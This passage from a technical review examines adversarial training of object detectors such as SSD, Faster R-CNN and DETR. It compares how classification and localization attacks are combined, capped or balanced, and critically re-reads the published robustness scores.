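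Measurements on clean images can miss a strong conflict between gradients that appears during an attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports gradient cosines for a classifier of small photographs, where the attacker must fool the classifier and also keep down two scores designed to expose adversarial images. On 1,000 clean images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering one of these scores were nearly unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.03. On 1,000 images that PGD had already turned into successful attacks, the median was −0.76, and 99.8% of the cosines were negative. With gradients of equal size, the formula above implies that a joint attack would keep about 70% of its strength in the first case and about a third in the second. These figures don't predict what a detector would show, because a score built to catch attacks is more likely to oppose them than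 a localization loss is.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison for an adversarially trained object detector. Recent studies report robustness instead. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong et al., 2026) uses stronger-of-two training as a baseline and scores detectors under classification and localization attacks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo et al., 2026) describes a network trained to rate and locate faint objects in CT scans. Before adversarial training, an attack that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded about half the time on each task. Adversarial training cut its success rate to 7% for classification, and to 13% when the training also covered localization. Such rates measure how well the finished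 network resists attacks, not whether its task gradients conflicted during training.

Awais and colleagues addressed the misalignment through a training experiment. They gave RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, a backbone adversarially pretrained as an image classifier, then trained the detector on one-step attacks built from different losses. Robust mAP was 25.2 after training on classification attacks, 21.6 on localization attacks and 21.2 on joint attacks. Conflicting gradients could explain why training on joint attacks did no better than training on localization attacks. However, the test used a ten-step classification attack, which favours a detector trained on classification attacks. Awais and colleagues suggest that the backbone's earlier training on classification attacks may explain the result.

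Even a clear conflict between gradients might matter little. The evidence from ordinary training, which concerns parameter gradients, is mixed. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted how often the gradients of two tasks had a negative cosine in each epoch and found little correlation with the networks' performance. *Learning Task-preferred Inference Routes for Gradient De-conflict in Multi-output DNNs* (2023) found that convergence was slower when there was more conflict. These findings are compatible, since a network may learn more slowly and still perform as well in the end. A convincing study of detectors would also need to show that greater conflict between the task gradients leads to less robustness.

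### Different features for classification and localization

Research on clean images has found a different kind of disagreement between the tasks. Cheng, Wei and colleagues argue in *Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) that classification and localization need different features. A boat is still a boat when it moves within a candidate box, so classification benefits from features that stay the same when the object shifts (translation invariance). Localization needs features that change with the shift so that the network can predict how far to move the box.

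Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on PASCAL VOC with the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. They added a second classification network that re-scores the detector's boxes, and varied how many of the backbone's four main stages (groups of layers) the two networks shared:

| Stages shared | mAP (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No second classifier | 79.8 | 0.09 |
| All four | 78.4 | 0.09 |
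| First three | 80.0 | 0.15 |
| First two | 82.8 | 0.65 |
| First only | 83.0 | 0.79 |

Accuracy rose steadily as the networks shared less, which Cheng and colleagues take as support for their view. But the second classifier needed its own copy of every stage it no longer shared, so it also became deeper and slower. It cropped each candidate box from the feature maps at an earlier stage too, which fits the classifier's input region to the size of the object and leaves out much of the surroundings.

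Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of cropping separately from the effect of sharing features. They varied where the second network cropped the boxes, while the two networks always shared only the first stage. With the earliest cropping, mAP was again 83.0, but with cropping after the last stage it was 79.8, the same as with no second classifier. Separate features therefore brought no gain on their own, so the rise from 78.4 to 83.0 is weaker evidence against sharing than it first appears.

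Many detectors nevertheless split the layers after the backbone into one branch per task, a design known as a decoupled head. *Dually Supervised Feature Pyramid for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2019) acknowledges that the split also increases the head's capacity, so here too a gain may not come from the separation itself. Two other papers argue that a decoupled head separates the tasks too late. *Revisiting the Sibling Head in Object Detector* (2020) notes that both branches still start from the same candidate region, and it gives each task its own adjusted region. *Task-Specific Context Decoupling for Object Detection* (2023) notes that the branches also share a feature map, and it gives each branch a different one.

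The same issue arises in DETR, a family of transformer-based detectors. DETR uses a fixed set of vectors called queries, each of which gathers information from the image through cross-attention and yields one label and one box. In *Decoupled DETR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) gave each task its own copy of the decoder, the part of the network that processes the queries, and mapped which areas of the image each copy relied on. The classification copy relied mostly on an object's most distinctive parts, while the localization copy relied more on its edges.

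However, completely separate decoders raised average precision on MS-COCO only from 41.7 to 42.2. Separating the cross-attention while sharing the layers through which queries exchange information raised it to 43.1, and queries tailored to each task brought it to 43.6. The largest single gain, to 45.5, came with a change to the loss that ties the tasks together: the target class score now depends on how well the box fits. The two tasks benefit from coordination even though they draw on different parts of the image.

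Zhang, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Localize to Classify and Classify to Localize*, focus on that coordination. They use the term "task misalignment" for detections that combine a correct label with a badly placed box, or a good box with a wrong label. They trace the problem to the rule that matches default boxes to objects by overlap alone, and they let each task's predictions influence the matches used to train the other. A default box becomes a positive example for classification if the network's predicted box fits the object well. For localization, they replace the default box's overlap with

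$$\text{IoU}^{(\sigma - p)/\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the predicted score for the correct class and $\sigma$ is 2. An overlap of 0.4 with a score of 0.9 then counts as 0.60. On PASCAL VOC, across five combinations of detector and backbone, the method added 0.3 to 1.1 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 2.2 to 3.3 points at 0.75. Robustness studies that use only the 0.5 threshold would hardly register this kind of misalignment.

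Detector designers still separate the two tasks. *CF-YOLO* (2026) justifies its decoupled head by the same difference in how each task's features should respond to a shift. *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025) splits DETR's queries by task. *DCA* (2025) splits the decoder but shares weights between the two halves, which keeps its parameter count comparable to that of other detectors.

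### Why competing features do not imply conflicting attacks

Competition over shared features is parameter competition, which can occur without directional conflict, and the reverse is also possible. A small linear network makes this concrete. Suppose that it computes two features from an image $x$, $h_1 = w_1 \cdot x$ and $h_2 = w_2 \cdot x$. Let $a = (a_1, a_2)$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the two features, and $b = (b_1, b_2)$ that of the localization loss. The inner products of the parameter gradients and of the task gradients are then

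$$p_c \cdot p_l = (a \cdot b)\,\|x\|^2, \qquad g_c \cdot g_l = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The parameter gradients conflict whenever $a \cdot b$ is negative, but the task gradients also depend on how similar the two features are. If $w_1 = w_2$, $a = (2, -1)$ and $b = (-1, 2)$, the parameter gradients have a cosine of −0.8, while the task gradients are identical. The same attack is therefore the best one against both tasks, even though their parameter gradients conflict.

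Now let classification use only the first feature and localization only the second, so that $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. The tasks then share no weights, and their parameter gradients have an inner product of zero. But if $w_2 = -w_1$, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image point in opposite directions, and every change to the image that raises one loss lowers the other. Complete decoupling can therefore remove competition over parameters while leaving attacks on the two tasks in full conflict.

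*DeCo-DETR* (2026) applies such a separation. It trains a detector both to place boxes and to match objects to category names outside a fixed list, two objectives that it describes as "often conflicting". During training, it stops the gradients of the matching loss before they reach the features used for detection, so the matching loss cannot change the weights that produce those features. An attacker who knows the network can still compute the gradients of both losses with respect to the pixels, and these gradients may point in similar or opposing directions.

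## Training on the stronger of two attacks: the SSD experiments

Stronger-of-two training builds separate attacks on the classification and localization losses, so their gradients never cancel, and trains on the stronger one. Separating the two tasks inside the network doesn't stop attacks on them from conflicting. Zhang and Wang compared stronger-of-two training with training on classification attacks, localization attacks and joint attacks. Their comparison is the original evidence that the conflict makes adversarial training of detectors less effective.

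### The algorithm

For each image $x$ in a batch, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It picks a random image $\tilde{x}$ within the budget of $x$.
2. It computes the gradient of each loss at $\tilde{x}$ and takes one step of size ε along the signs of each gradient. Pulling the results back into the allowed set gives two attacked images:

$$x_{cls} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{cls}(\tilde{x}))\right), \qquad x_{loc} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(\tilde{x} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{loc}(\tilde{x}))\right)$$

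3. It computes the total loss, $L_{cls} + L_{loc}$, on both images and keeps the one with the higher total.
4. After doing this for the whole batch, it updates the weights to lower the average total loss on the images it kept.

The update uses both losses whichever attack is stronger, so an image attacked using only the localization loss still trains the detector to classify. The detector never trains on unaltered images. The attacks are milder than the budget allows, because the random start moves about half of the pixel values in the wrong direction and the single step doesn't bring those values to the limit. On average, a pixel value ends up 0.75ε from its original value, or 6 levels out of the 8 allowed.

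Ordinary training needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Stronger-of-two training needs four forward passes, one on the random image, one on each of the two attacked images, and one on the final batch. It also needs three backward passes, one for each attack and one for the weight update. Training on a one-step joint attack needs two forward and two backward passes, so keeping the attacks separate adds two forward passes and one backward pass per image.

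The *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) gives a much higher count of 23 backward passes: 20 to build the attacks, 2 to choose between them and 1 to update the weights. This assumes ten steps per task, whereas Zhang and Wang's published algorithm takes one. With one step, the same method gives 5 backward passes, and choosing between the attacks doesn't require any.

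### Which attack wins

Step 3 keeps the classification attack when

$$L_{cls}(x_{cls}) - L_{cls}(x_{loc}) \;>\; L_{loc}(x_{loc}) - L_{loc}(x_{cls})$$

The left side is how much more the classification attack raises the classification loss than the localization attack does. The right side is how much more the localization attack raises the localization loss. Doubling the weight of the classification loss would double the left side, so scale imbalance can determine which attack counts as stronger, as it did in the three-pixel example.

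With SSD's usual weights, the classification attack is probably stronger on most images. Dong and colleagues found that classification attacks raised the classification loss far more than localization attacks raised the localization loss, and concluded that the classification part of the detector is more fragile. Their measurement doesn't show which attack is stronger, because a localization attack also raises the classification loss, which shrinks the left side of the inequality.

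Zhang and Wang don't report how often each attack was the stronger one. Neither do Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), who apply the same rule to another family of detectors in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. The algorithm already chooses between the attacks for every image, so counting how often it picks each one would take almost no extra work. Without these counts, readers can't tell whether the detector trained on a real mixture of attacks or mostly on classification attacks.

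### Zhang and Wang's comparison

Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch on PASCAL VOC in five ways and tested each detector with ε = 8. Besides attacks on the two losses, they used two attacks from earlier work. DAG assigns wrong labels to objects and changes the image step by step until the detector outputs them. RAP, designed for two-stage detectors, combines a loss on labels with a loss on box shape. The mAP scores, in percent, were:

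| Training images | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localization attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Joint attacks | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Stronger-of-two training beat joint training in every column, by 2.1 to 10.8 points. Zhang and Wang attribute the weak results of joint training to conflict between the task gradients.

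Its advantage over training on classification attacks alone is much narrower. The case for adding localization attacks rests almost entirely on a 7.3-point gain under the classification attack, because the other four scores differ by between −0.3 and +1.5 points.

The 7.3-point gap is hard to explain. If the classification attack was stronger on nearly every image, the two methods would produce nearly the same detector, which fits the other four columns but not this gap. If the localization attack was often stronger, the detector became more robust to classification attacks while training on fewer of them, which could happen if the two kinds of attack complement each other. The comparison doesn't include training on one of the two attacks chosen at random, which would have helped to show whether variety was enough or the selection rule mattered.

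Oddly, each of the two single-source detectors did better than the other against the attack it had not trained on. Under the classification attack, the detector trained on localization attacks scored 23.7 and the one trained on classification attacks scored 21.8. Under the localization attack, the localization-trained detector scored 26.5 and the classification-trained one scored 32.2. A shared backbone can explain why training on one attack also helps against the other, but not why it helps more than training on the other attack directly.

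Gradient masking might explain this result, because one-step training can leave a detector protected only against one-step attacks. A detector trained on classification attacks would then have false protection against those attacks. The DAG scores partly fit this explanation. DAG also targets class labels but builds its attack differently, and the detector trained on classification attacks scored much higher against it, 28.0 to 17.2.

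The detector trained on localization attacks may have scored higher under the classification attack simply because its clean mAP was 5.2 points higher. It kept 46% of its clean mAP under that attack, and the detector trained on classification attacks kept 47%. Under the localization attack, the difference remains large even as a share of clean mAP. The detector trained on localization attacks kept 51%, and the one trained on classification attacks kept 69%.

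### The joint attack's low clean score

Training on the joint attack gave the lowest clean mAP in the comparison, 33.4 points below ordinary training and 8.0 below training on classification attacks. This counts against the idea that gradient cancellation made the joint attack too weak, because a detector trained on a weak attack should resemble one trained on clean images, with high clean mAP and little robustness.

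This detector kept 47% of its clean mAP under the classification attack and 70% under the localization attack, almost the same shares as the detector trained on classification attacks. Its low mAP under attack therefore mostly reflects its low clean mAP.

The detector scored higher under RAP (40.8) than on clean images (38.7), so its RAP score is poor evidence of robustness. The difference suggests that the detector had adapted too closely to altered images. The training attacks use the true labels and boxes, so the pattern of altered pixels can contain clues to the right answer. A network that never sees clean images may learn to rely on those clues and do worse without them. Insufficient training could also explain the low clean score.

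Directional conflict may still have contributed, for instance by making the joint attack change erratically from one update to the next. But that would be a different mechanism from a weak attack, and Zhang and Wang's scores aren't enough to tell it apart from an unsuccessful training run.

Zhang and Wang's other experiments don't help with this question because they compare stronger-of-two training only with training on clean images. With other backbones and detectors, stronger-of-two training raised mAP under DAG from at most 0.5 to between 22.9 and 29.4. On MS-COCO, it raised SSD's mAP under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5. These results are good evidence that adversarial training helps a range of detectors, but Zhang and Wang compared different training attacks only for SSD on PASCAL VOC.

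### A second comparison, with ten-step attacks

Dong and colleagues' later results table reprints Zhang and Wang's scores for both single-source methods and for stronger-of-two training, so the matching numbers aren't a replication. The row for stronger-of-two training also combines results from two different detectors. Its scores under the classification and localization attacks come from Zhang and Wang, while its score of 18.2 under a class-balanced joint attack matches one that Chen and colleagues reported for their own version of the method.

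Chen and colleagues provide a more useful comparison. They fine-tuned an SSD that had already learned from clean images, and used a faster version of stronger-of-two training. They tested with one-step and ten-step attacks, again with ε = 8 on PASCAL VOC:

| Training attacks | Clean | A_cls, 1 step | A_loc, 1 step | A_cls, 10 steps | A_loc, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 46.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
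| Localization | 51.9 | 26.3 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 27.9 |
| Stronger of two, fast | 46.6 | 31.1 | 41.8 | 22.1 | 35.1 |

Under the ten-step classification attack, where Zhang and Wang had found their large gain, stronger-of-two training scored 1.5 points lower than training on classification attacks alone. Under the ten-step localization attack, it scored 1.7 points higher. Its lead under the single-step localization attack had been 7.5 points, so most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the attack became stronger.

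The crossed pattern also disappeared. Under ten-step attacks, the detector trained on classification attacks beat the one trained on localization attacks on both tests, by 9.0 and 5.5 points. The only advantage of training on localization attacks was higher clean mAP.

These rows need some caution because it isn't clear where all the numbers come from. The official code was not available, and Zhang and Wang had not stated how many steps their training attacks took, so Chen and colleagues reimplemented the method and chose the number of steps that came closest to the published results. They say they also present the original results for the two single-source methods and stronger-of-two training. The clean scores for the two single-source detectors, 46.7 and 51.9, match Zhang and Wang's exactly. Newly trained detectors would be unlikely to match both scores by chance, especially since the two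 papers' undefended detectors scored 75.2 and 72.1.

Three of the four ten-step scores for the single-source detectors are 1.2 to 1.8 points above Zhang and Wang's. The fourth, for the detector trained on localization attacks and tested under the classification attack, is 14.6, which is 9.1 points below their 23.7. The crossed pattern disappears because of this one score.

If both papers tested the same detectors, the gap between Zhang and Wang's 23.7 and Chen and colleagues' 14.6 is suspicious, because the other three scores hardly changed. If Chen and colleagues trained new detectors, the original result failed to replicate. The 23.7 is unlikely to be a typo made after the averages were calculated, because Zhang and Wang's column average of 23.2 is correct only with that score. An earlier error is still possible. Either way, the 23.7 is weak evidence that training on localization attacks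 protects well against classification attacks.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The attacks used for testing are one likely reason. Zhang and Wang's table gives the budget but no number of steps, and Li and colleagues found that the step sizes in earlier tests had made detectors look too robust. Li and colleagues later tested an SSD of their own, trained with a version of this method, using 20 steps of size ε/4. The three sets of scores for stronger-of-two training are:

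| Study | Clean | A_cls | A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, 10 steps | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| Li and colleagues, 20 steps | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |

The score under the classification attack falls from one study to the next, as expected if the tests became stronger. But the score under the localization attack rises, and a stronger test can't raise the same detector's score. Either the detectors also differed, or Zhang and Wang's localization attack was unusually effective. Their undefended SSD scored 0.0 under it, while the undefended detectors in the other two studies scored 4.3 and 5.3.

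The two studies trained their detectors differently. Zhang and Wang started from random weights and scheduled their last learning-rate cut after 80,000 batches of 32 images, about 155 passes through the training set. Chen and colleagues started from a working detector and made their last cut at the 20th pass. A detector with random weights has to learn what objects look like from attacked images alone, while a fine-tuned one only has to adapt, so the choice of attack could easily matter more in one case than in the other.

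Another difference is the fast variant, which uses free adversarial training. This method processes each batch several times in a row (four here). Each backward pass provides both a weight update and a new step of the attack, so building attacks adds almost no computation. The drawback is that each weight update uses an attack built against slightly older weights.

This shortcut probably doesn't explain the missing gain. On MS-COCO, Chen and colleagues trained detectors with both the fast and full versions of stronger-of-two training. The fast version scored 24.2 on clean images and 13.0 under the ten-step classification attack, compared with 19.0 and 11.0 for the full version. Both scored the same under the localization attack. Li and colleagues compared the shortcut with full ten-step training on Faster R-CNN, using joint attacks. Full training took about ten times as long, but every score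 differed by less than a point.

The number of repeats does matter, however. With two passes per batch instead of four, Li and colleagues' detector scored 6.0 points higher on clean images and 6.5 points lower under the classification attack. Weaker training attacks would be expected to have this effect. Zhang and Wang, by contrast, found a low clean score with joint training.

Chance may also have affected the results, since neither comparison reports repeated training runs. Scores can shift by about a point for unimportant reasons. When Li and colleagues doubled the length of training for one Faster R-CNN, its mAP fell by 1.0 point under each of the two single-task attacks. Differences of one or two points, like those between Chen and colleagues' stronger-of-two and classification-only detectors, therefore mean little. Zhang and Wang's 7.3-point gain is probably too large to be ordinary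 variation, but a single poor run of classification-only training could have produced it.

### Joint training tested again

Chen and colleagues' comparison of the single-source methods leaves open whether separate attacks are better than a plain joint attack, which was Zhang and Wang's central claim. Li and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC with two detectors, both of which had first learned from clean images:

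| Detector and training | Clean | A_cls | A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, stronger of two | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| SSD, joint | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, stronger of two | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, joint | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |

Zhang and Wang's joint detector had been 10.8 points behind under the classification attack, but here the joint detectors were 1.1 and 0.8 points ahead. The gap in clean mAP shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5 and 1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger-of-two training does not significantly improve on joint training when the test uses small steps. Two more pairs of detectors, which started from more robust backbones, also differed by no more than 1.4 points in these tests.

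These results suggest that the very poor joint detector of 2019 was a product of its particular training conditions. They aren't an exact replication, though, because Li and colleagues define stronger-of-two training differently. Their formula builds a single attack that maximizes

$$\sum_i \max\left(\ell_{cls,i},\; \ell_{loc,i}\right)$$

where $\ell_{cls,i}$ and $\ell_{loc,i}$ are the two losses for object $i$. The choice between tasks then happens separately for each object and while the attack is being built. Zhang and Wang instead finish two attacks on the whole image and choose between them afterwards. Under Li and colleagues' formula, one image change can target the label of one object and the box of another, so the gradients of the two losses can still cancel at pixels that affect both objects.

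## Joint attacks with limited or balanced losses

Another way to handle two conflicting losses is to keep the joint attack but prevent either loss from dominating it. Chen and colleagues did this, partly because they objected that an attack selected for one task may do little harm to the other. An image altered only to change labels could leave the boxes where they were, so training on it might not help the network place them much better.

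The objection is fairly weak for an undefended SSD, because Zhang and Wang found that each single-task attack on it damaged both tasks. It could matter more for a robust detector, where attacking one task does less damage to the other. But the plain joint attack also suffers from scale imbalance.

### Capping the loss of each task

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to stop counting a loss once it passes a threshold β:

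$$\hat{L}_t(x') = \min\left(L_t(x'),\, \beta_t\right), \qquad t \in \{cls, loc\}$$

The attack then maximizes $\hat{L}_{cls} + \hat{L}_{loc}$. They call training on this attack task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT).

Capping a loss at β leaves its gradient unchanged below β and sets it to zero above β, so the task has no effect on the attack until its loss drops below β again. In the three-pixel example, suppose the classification gradient is multiplied by ten, to $(30, -10, 20)$, while the localization gradient stays at $(-1, 2, 1)$. With ε = 1 and ten steps of 0.1, the plain joint attack moves in the classification direction at every step, which raises the classification loss by 60 and lowers the localization loss by 2.

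Now suppose that the classification loss starts at 1 and is capped at 6, while the localization loss stays below its own cap. The first step raises the classification loss to 7, so the attack stops using its gradient. The second step follows the localization gradient alone, which lowers the classification loss to 5, so the attack uses the classification gradient again. After ten steps, the classification loss is 5 and the localization loss has risen by 2.2. The total has risen by only 6.2, compared with 58 for the plain attack, but the attack has harmed both tasks. For a single box, a classification loss of 5 means the correct class has a probability of 0.7%.

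A cap therefore corrects the scale and also avoids some directional conflict. While the classification loss is above its cap, no classification gradient opposes the localization gradient, so the attack works on the two tasks in turn. Dividing the classification loss by ten would correct only the scale. It would restore the original joint attack, which here raises the classification loss by 40 and the localization loss by 2.

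Capping both losses at the same value may not balance the tasks either, because the losses measure different things and equal values need not be equally bad for the detector. For one box, a classification loss of 6 means the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.25%, while a localization loss of 6 could mean that all four offsets are wrong by 2.

Chen and colleagues' formula for TOAT applies the cap to the weight update as well as the attack. Taken literally, this means the network would learn nothing about a task whose loss was above the cap, which is where it most needs to improve. Their published algorithm, written for a later version of the method, avoids this by using the capped losses to build the attack and the ordinary loss to update the weights.

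### Capping each object separately

A cap on a task's average loss can stop the attack on that task too early. Suppose an image contains three objects with classification losses of 20, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 6.7, so a cap of 6 removes the classification gradient even though the detector still labels two of the objects correctly.

Chen and colleagues therefore also cap each loss of each object, a method they call object-wise adversarial training (OWAT). In the example, only the first object stops influencing the attack, which continues on the other two. They borrowed the idea from research on universal perturbations, in which a single pattern of pixel changes has to fool a classifier on many images. A cap prevents one badly misclassified image from dominating the search for that pattern. Similarly, a single change to a photograph has to harm the detection of all the objects in it.

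"Object" here means a matched default box. A real object that matches five default boxes counts five times, and the attack targets all five boxes instead of only the best match. A class-wise version (CWAT) also averages the losses within each class, so that a class with many objects in the image doesn't outweigh a class with only one.

### Results with different caps

Chen and colleagues trained SSD with various caps and tested it on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8. The table gives mAP in percent under ten-step attacks, with their fast version of stronger-of-two training for comparison:

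| Training | Cap on A_cls loss | Cap on A_loc loss | Clean | A_cls | A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | none | none | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| Joint, capped per task | 2 | 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| Joint, capped per task | 4 | 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 |
| Joint, capped per task | 6 | 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| Joint, capped per task | 8 | 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| Joint, capped per task | 2 | 4 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 29.2 |
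| Joint, capped per task | 4 | 2 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 33.7 |
| Joint, capped per task | 2 | 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| Joint, capped per task | 6 | 2 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 31.6 |
| Joint, capped per object | 6 | 6 | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 |
| Stronger of two, fast | none | none | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |

Without caps, joint training scored 4.8 points below stronger-of-two training under the classification attack and 4.1 points below under the localization attack. The two detectors had almost the same clean mAP, so a poor clean score can't explain the gap, though it could in Zhang and Wang's comparison. The result supports their ranking of the two methods but conflicts with the later comparison by Li and colleagues, in which the methods differed by about a point at most under either attack.

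Capping each task's loss at 6 closed nearly all of the gap under the classification attack and more than half of it under the localization attack. The detector trained with per-object caps did better still, beating stronger-of-two training by 0.8 points under the classification attack, 2.1 points under the localization attack, and 5.2 points on clean images.

The uncapped detector is also a reasonable control for the per-object method. Without caps, the objects' losses add up to the ordinary loss, and dividing the sum by the number of objects doesn't change the gradient signs that the attack follows.

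The joint attack caught up once its losses were limited, as it should if scale imbalance had been holding it back. If directional conflict were the whole problem, limiting the losses in any way should have helped only to the extent that caps make the attack alternate between tasks. These scores are the best evidence in the paper that scale imbalance is part of the joint attack's weakness. The evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues don't report which loss was larger during training or how often either one reached its cap.

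Chen and colleagues report one ablation score per setting, on the same test set as their main results, and they chose caps of 6 after comparing these scores. The best of eight capped settings would probably beat a single uncapped run even if caps had no effect. With caps of 6, the gain under the classification attack is 4.5 points, which is larger than the one-point differences that chance seems to produce, but the selection probably inflates it.

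Part of the improvement also comes from higher clean mAP. With caps of 2, the detector scored 1.8 points more than the uncapped one under the classification attack, but it kept about the same share of its clean mAP (36%, compared with 37% for the uncapped detector). Caps of 6 raised this share to 51%. Per-object caps raised it to 44% and improved clean mAP.

The clean scores are hard to explain. Clean mAP falls from 53.5 to 34.3 as the equal caps rise from 2 to 8, yet it is 46.9 without caps. A higher cap interferes less with the attack, so the scores should approach the uncapped result as the cap rises, but at 8 clean mAP is 12.6 points below it.

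Oddly, the detector with caps of 8 also scored 4.6 points higher under a one-step localization attack (38.9) than on clean images. Zhang and Wang's joint detector had a similar result under RAP, perhaps for the same reasons. The ablation therefore doesn't establish a smooth relation between the cap and robustness.

With unequal caps, all three detectors with a classification cap of 2 scored lower under the localization attack than the uncapped detector did. This is also puzzling, because a low cap on the classification loss should leave more of the attack to localization and so teach the detector to resist localization attacks better. The training attack may have stopped attacking each label too soon, since at a loss of 2 on a single box, the correct class still has a probability of 14%. Localization attacks also damage labels, so a detector with less robust labels would lose mAP under both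 kinds of attack.

Caps of 4 did 3.0 points better than caps of 2 against ten-step localization attacks and practically the same against ten-step classification attacks. Caps of 2 did better only against one-step attacks, both localization and classification. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern differently, writing that caps of 2 protect better against localization attacks and caps of 4 against classification attacks.

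### Comparing the strength of the attacks

The training scores don't show directly whether a capped joint attack is stronger than the attack that stronger-of-two training selects. Chen and colleagues also ran both attacks on the same detectors, in ten steps with ε = 8. The mAP that each attack left, in percent, was:

| Detector | Selected attack | Joint attack, capped per object |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended SSD | 1.1 | 1.5 |
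| SSD trained with per-object caps | 22.5 | 22.9 |
| SSD trained with class-wise weighting | 22.0 | 22.4 |

The selected attack did slightly more damage every time, but a difference of 0.4 points is too small to matter. On the detector trained with per-object caps, it left a lower average precision than the capped joint attack for 11 of the 20 classes, a higher one for 5, and the same for 4. The largest per-class difference was 2.4 points, for buses. Chen and colleagues call the two attacks similar.

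This weakens their original objection. If selected attacks left one branch of the detector unharmed, an attack on both branches should lower mAP further. But mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 may not reflect the difference, because a joint attack could shift boxes moderately without lowering it. Chen and colleagues don't report label accuracy and box overlap separately.

The same detector scored 22.9% mAP under a pure classification attack, 37.2% under a pure localization attack, and 22.5% under the selected attack. If the selection rule had often picked localization attacks of ordinary strength, the last score should have been well above 22.9%. The rule probably picked the classification attack on most images, and the localization attack mainly where it was about as damaging. If the rule also mostly picks classification attacks during training, stronger-of-two training is close to training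 on classification attacks alone, which would explain why Chen and colleagues found such similar scores for the two methods under the classification attack.

Per-object caps lost their advantage on MS-COCO. The detector trained with them scored 21.1 on clean images, 10.0 under the classification attack and 14.0 under the localization attack, while the fast version of stronger-of-two training scored 24.2, 13.0 and 13.4. Caps on each task also did worse than the fast version on all three tests. The joint attack outperformed it under both attacks only with class-wise weighting, which scored 14.2 for classification and 15.5 for localization. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of objects and classes in a typical MS-COCO image. They give no uncapped joint result for MS-COCO, so the effect of the caps alone on that dataset is unknown.

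*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) adds a class-balancing loss to a multi-task method and reports substantial gains in mAP under PGD on PASCAL VOC and on DIOR, a dataset of aerial and satellite images. The combined gain doesn't show how much balancing classification and localization contributed.

The joint attack is faster to compute because one gradient covers both tasks. Chen and colleagues' fast class-wise method trained 3.19 times as fast as full stronger-of-two training on the same four GPUs, although much of the speedup comes from reusing gradients between the attack and the weight update.

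The class-wise method's training attack is coarse, however. In the published algorithm, every step moves each pixel value by the full budget, so when the attack starts from an unaltered image, a value can only be at its lower limit, its original level or its upper limit. Li and colleagues retested the method with stronger attacks and found that it, like stronger-of-two training, had given "a false sense of security".

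### Adaptive weights and momentum

Weights can balance the classification and localization losses without switching either one off. In *基于动量加速和任务均衡的目标检测对抗训练方法* ("An adversarial training method for object detection based on momentum acceleration and task balancing"), Long Sheng (陇盛) and colleagues (2026) combine adaptive weights with a faster search for attacks. Their weights adjust the relative influence of the two losses during training, whereas SSD's usual weight α is fixed.

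The faster search uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a 1983 optimization method. Ordinary PGD uses only the gradient at the current image. Momentum carries over part of the previous step, and Nesterov's version computes the gradient at the point that movement would reach. Steps in similar directions reinforce one another, while changes of direction partly cancel. Long and colleagues prove that their version converges at the same rate as the original method. However, Nesterov's original guarantee is for convex problems, and a detector's loss isn't convex.

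Momentum could also help with directional conflict. At pixels where the classification and localization gradients nearly cancel, the sign of their sum can flip from one step to the next. Averaging the gradients over several steps makes the attack less erratic at those pixels without changing the weight of either loss.

The ablations vary balancing, momentum and the number of attack steps during training, so it is possible to separate their effects. The mAP scores, in percent, were:

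| Training attack | Steps | VOC, A_cls | VOC, A_loc | COCO, A_cls | COCO, A_loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 39.44 | 47.03 | 1.85 | 8.09 |
| PGD | 20 | 43.72 | 50.53 | 6.96 | 11.88 |
| PGD, balanced | 10 | 48.54 | 51.12 | 1.79 | 7.98 |
| PGD, balanced | 20 | 49.43 | 51.92 | 11.05 | 13.71 |
| Momentum | 10 | 42.19 | 55.52 | 13.46 | 20.81 |
| Momentum | 20 | 44.70 | 56.61 | 16.50 | 22.24 |
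| Momentum, balanced | 10 | 41.55 | 55.27 | 16.31 | 20.46 |
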